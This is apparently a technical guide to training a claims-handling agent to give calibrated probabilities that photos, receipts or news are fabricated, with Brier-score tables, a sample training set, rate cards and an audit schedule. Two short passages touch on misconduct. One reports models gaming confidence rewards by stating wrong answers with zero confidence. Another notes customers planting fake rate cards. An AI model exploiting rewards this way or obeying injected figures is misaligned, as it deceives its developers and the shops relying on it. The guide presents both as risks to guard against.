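In a hypothetical set of 1,000 photos, claimants sent 200, of which 40 (20%) are fabricated, and couriers sent 800, of which 8 (1%) are fabricated. The table shows how four models would score.

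| Model | Answer for claimants' photos | Answer for couriers' photos | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-date trust | 1% | 1% | 0.047 |
| Blanket distrust | 20% | 20% | 0.069 |
| Right rate for each channel | 20% | 1% | 0.040 |
| Right rates and better discrimination | 80% or 5% | 1% | 0.022 |

The distrustful model is exactly right about claimants, but it scores worse than the model that never changed, because the penalty on each of the 792 authentic courier photos has risen from 0.0001 to 0.04. The model in the last row gives 40 of the claimants' photos an 80% chance of being fabricated, and 32 of them are. It gives the other 160 a 5% chance, and 8 of them are. The score therefore rewards discrimination as well as calibration.

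The result depends on including the couriers' photos. On the claimants' photos alone, the distrustful model would score 0.16 and the trusting one 0.20, so training would push the model towards blanket distrust.

A training set made only of fakes is worse still, because every outcome is 1 and the model can score perfectly by answering "100% fabricated" without looking at the picture. If half the items are fakes, a model that can't tell fakes from authentic photos does best by answering 50%, even if only 5% of the photos it sees in use are fabricated. A developer who needs the extra fakes for training can correct for this by giving each authentic item more weight. In this example, each authentic item would need to count 19 times as much as each fake.

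When a model also has to produce an answer, developers can reward both the answer and the confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), the reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the model's stated confidence in it. If a model honestly states its chance p of being right, its expected reward is p², which is always highest for the answer most likely to be correct.

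Other combinations have loopholes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one that arises with the logarithmic score, another proper rule. A model that is 50% sure of its answer would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, so it would do better to give an answer it knew to be wrong, with zero confidence, and earn 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models exploit some confidence rewards on practical datasets too.

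An agent judging photos can't use this trick, because it doesn't choose whether a photo is fabricated. But it could learn to give accurate probabilities and still pay the same claims as before, much as warnings improved models' credibility ratings without making their actions more discriminating. Training should therefore also score the agent's decisions, using the costs of wrongly paying and wrongly refusing claims.

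### A sample training set

The set below has 12,000 cases for an agent that handles refunds and supplier payments and sometimes has to check the news. The shares are illustrative, and a developer should replace them with audit results.

| Evidence and channel | Cases | Fabricated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage photo from a new account | 3,000 | 300 | 10% |
| Damage photo from a customer with a long, clean record | 3,000 | 30 | 1% |
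| Damage photo from the courier | 2,000 | 4 | 0.2% |
| Scanned invoice or receipt from a claimant | 2,000 | 100 | 5% |
| News report of an event after the model's cutoff | 1,500 | 15 | 1% |
| Voice message from an unknown number asking for a payment | 500 | 250 | 50% |

Each of the 699 fabricated items needs to be matched with an authentic item of the same kind, from the same channel, on a similar subject. For a generated picture of a crushed box, someone should crush a real box and photograph it. Both files should go through the shop's upload form, or the model may learn to tell them apart by file format. The remaining authentic items keep the proportions of authentic and fabricated items realistic.

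Each case should give the item's stated date and the date it reached the system. Half the authentic documents could be several years old. The model can then learn that an old date on a newly uploaded file proves little.

Some of the fakes in the test should come from generators not used in training, including the newest one available. Detection rates in SLED-1400 differed so much between generators that results on familiar ones would be a poor guide to results on the next one. The test should also include new products and customers, and one kind of evidence left out of training, such as video.

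At least a tenth of the authentic items should look suspicious. Examples include blurry photos, creased receipts, a real photo that the seller calls AI-generated, a photo that a phone brightened automatically, an accurate page that AI wrote, and surprising news that is true. If the rest of the evidence supports such an item, the agent should trust it and pay the claim or confirm the event.

The developer should put the evidence in the input and train the model only on the agent's response. In most cases the agent should do its task, and in the rest it should also state a probability, which the developer scores against what turned out to be true.

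Labels should come from physical inspection, returned goods or a known history rather than from a platform's past decisions, which include its mistakes. Ratings of news outlets are a weak substitute. Liao and Cao caution that the ratings they used are contested and centred on English-language media.

The four fabricated courier photos keep the share of fakes in the training data realistic, but they are far too few to teach a model what such a fake looks like. The 1,996 authentic photos teach the model to accept photos from couriers.

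### Looking up the rate

A model trained on this set would learn that about 10% of photos from new accounts are fabricated. If the share later rose to 20%, the model would be out of date again. In the acceptance test's example, the threshold for asking for more evidence was about 17%, so an agent that still assumed 10% would wrongly accept an ordinary photo.

A better approach is to teach the model to use a rate that the developer can change. The prompt could include a short *rate card* giving the current share of fabricated content in each channel, the date of the estimate and its source. The card should vary during training. Suppose a photo has a flaw that is three times as common in fakes as in real photos. The photo is about 6% likely to be fabricated if the card says 2%, and about 43% likely if it says 20%. A training batch with a 20% card should contain 20% fakes, because otherwise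 the model will learn to ignore the card.

Giving a model a number without such training may not be enough. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, two models moved towards a hinted answer even when the prompt gave the source's accuracy as 0%, and they moved further at 1% than at 5%. Models may be better at learning from a record of past cases. Guan cites 2026 work by Zhou and colleagues in which models adjusted their trust in other agents after seeing earlier interactions. If a model still handles the card badly after training, ordinary software can combine the rate with the model's evidence.

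The card must come from the developer. If the agent searched the web for the current rate of refund fraud, it might find an exaggerated figure from a company selling fraud detectors. A customer could also include a fake card in their message, so the agent should ignore any rate included with the evidence.

Some training cases should have no card, or one that is two years old. In those cases, the agent should rely more on checks that don't need a rate, such as asking the courier.

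### When to measure again

A rate card is only as accurate as its latest audit, and a trained model can get worse at spotting fakes even if it hasn't changed. The intervals in this schedule are a reasonable starting point for a busy shop.

| When | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Before and after any change to the model, its prompt or its search system | The acceptance test, and the weight the model gives each kind of evidence from each channel |
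| Every three months | The fabricated share in a random audit of each main channel |
| When a better generator becomes widely available | Hits on about 200 new fakes and false alarms on 200 recent authentic items |
| When phones or platforms change how they handle provenance records | The share of authentic items that arrive with a record |
| Every year | Everything, with new test items, because the old ones may have entered training data |

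Audits of 300 cases will probably reveal a rise from 10% to 20%, but they could easily miss one from 10% to 12%. A shop that needs to notice small changes will have to audit more cases or combine results from several quarters.

The developer can also use the results to decide what to fix. If only the share of fabricated items has changed, the developer can update the card without changing the model. If the agent is missing more of the new fakes, it needs new examples or a check that doesn't depend on appearance. If it now rejects more authentic items without catching more fakes, the developer should undo the last change.
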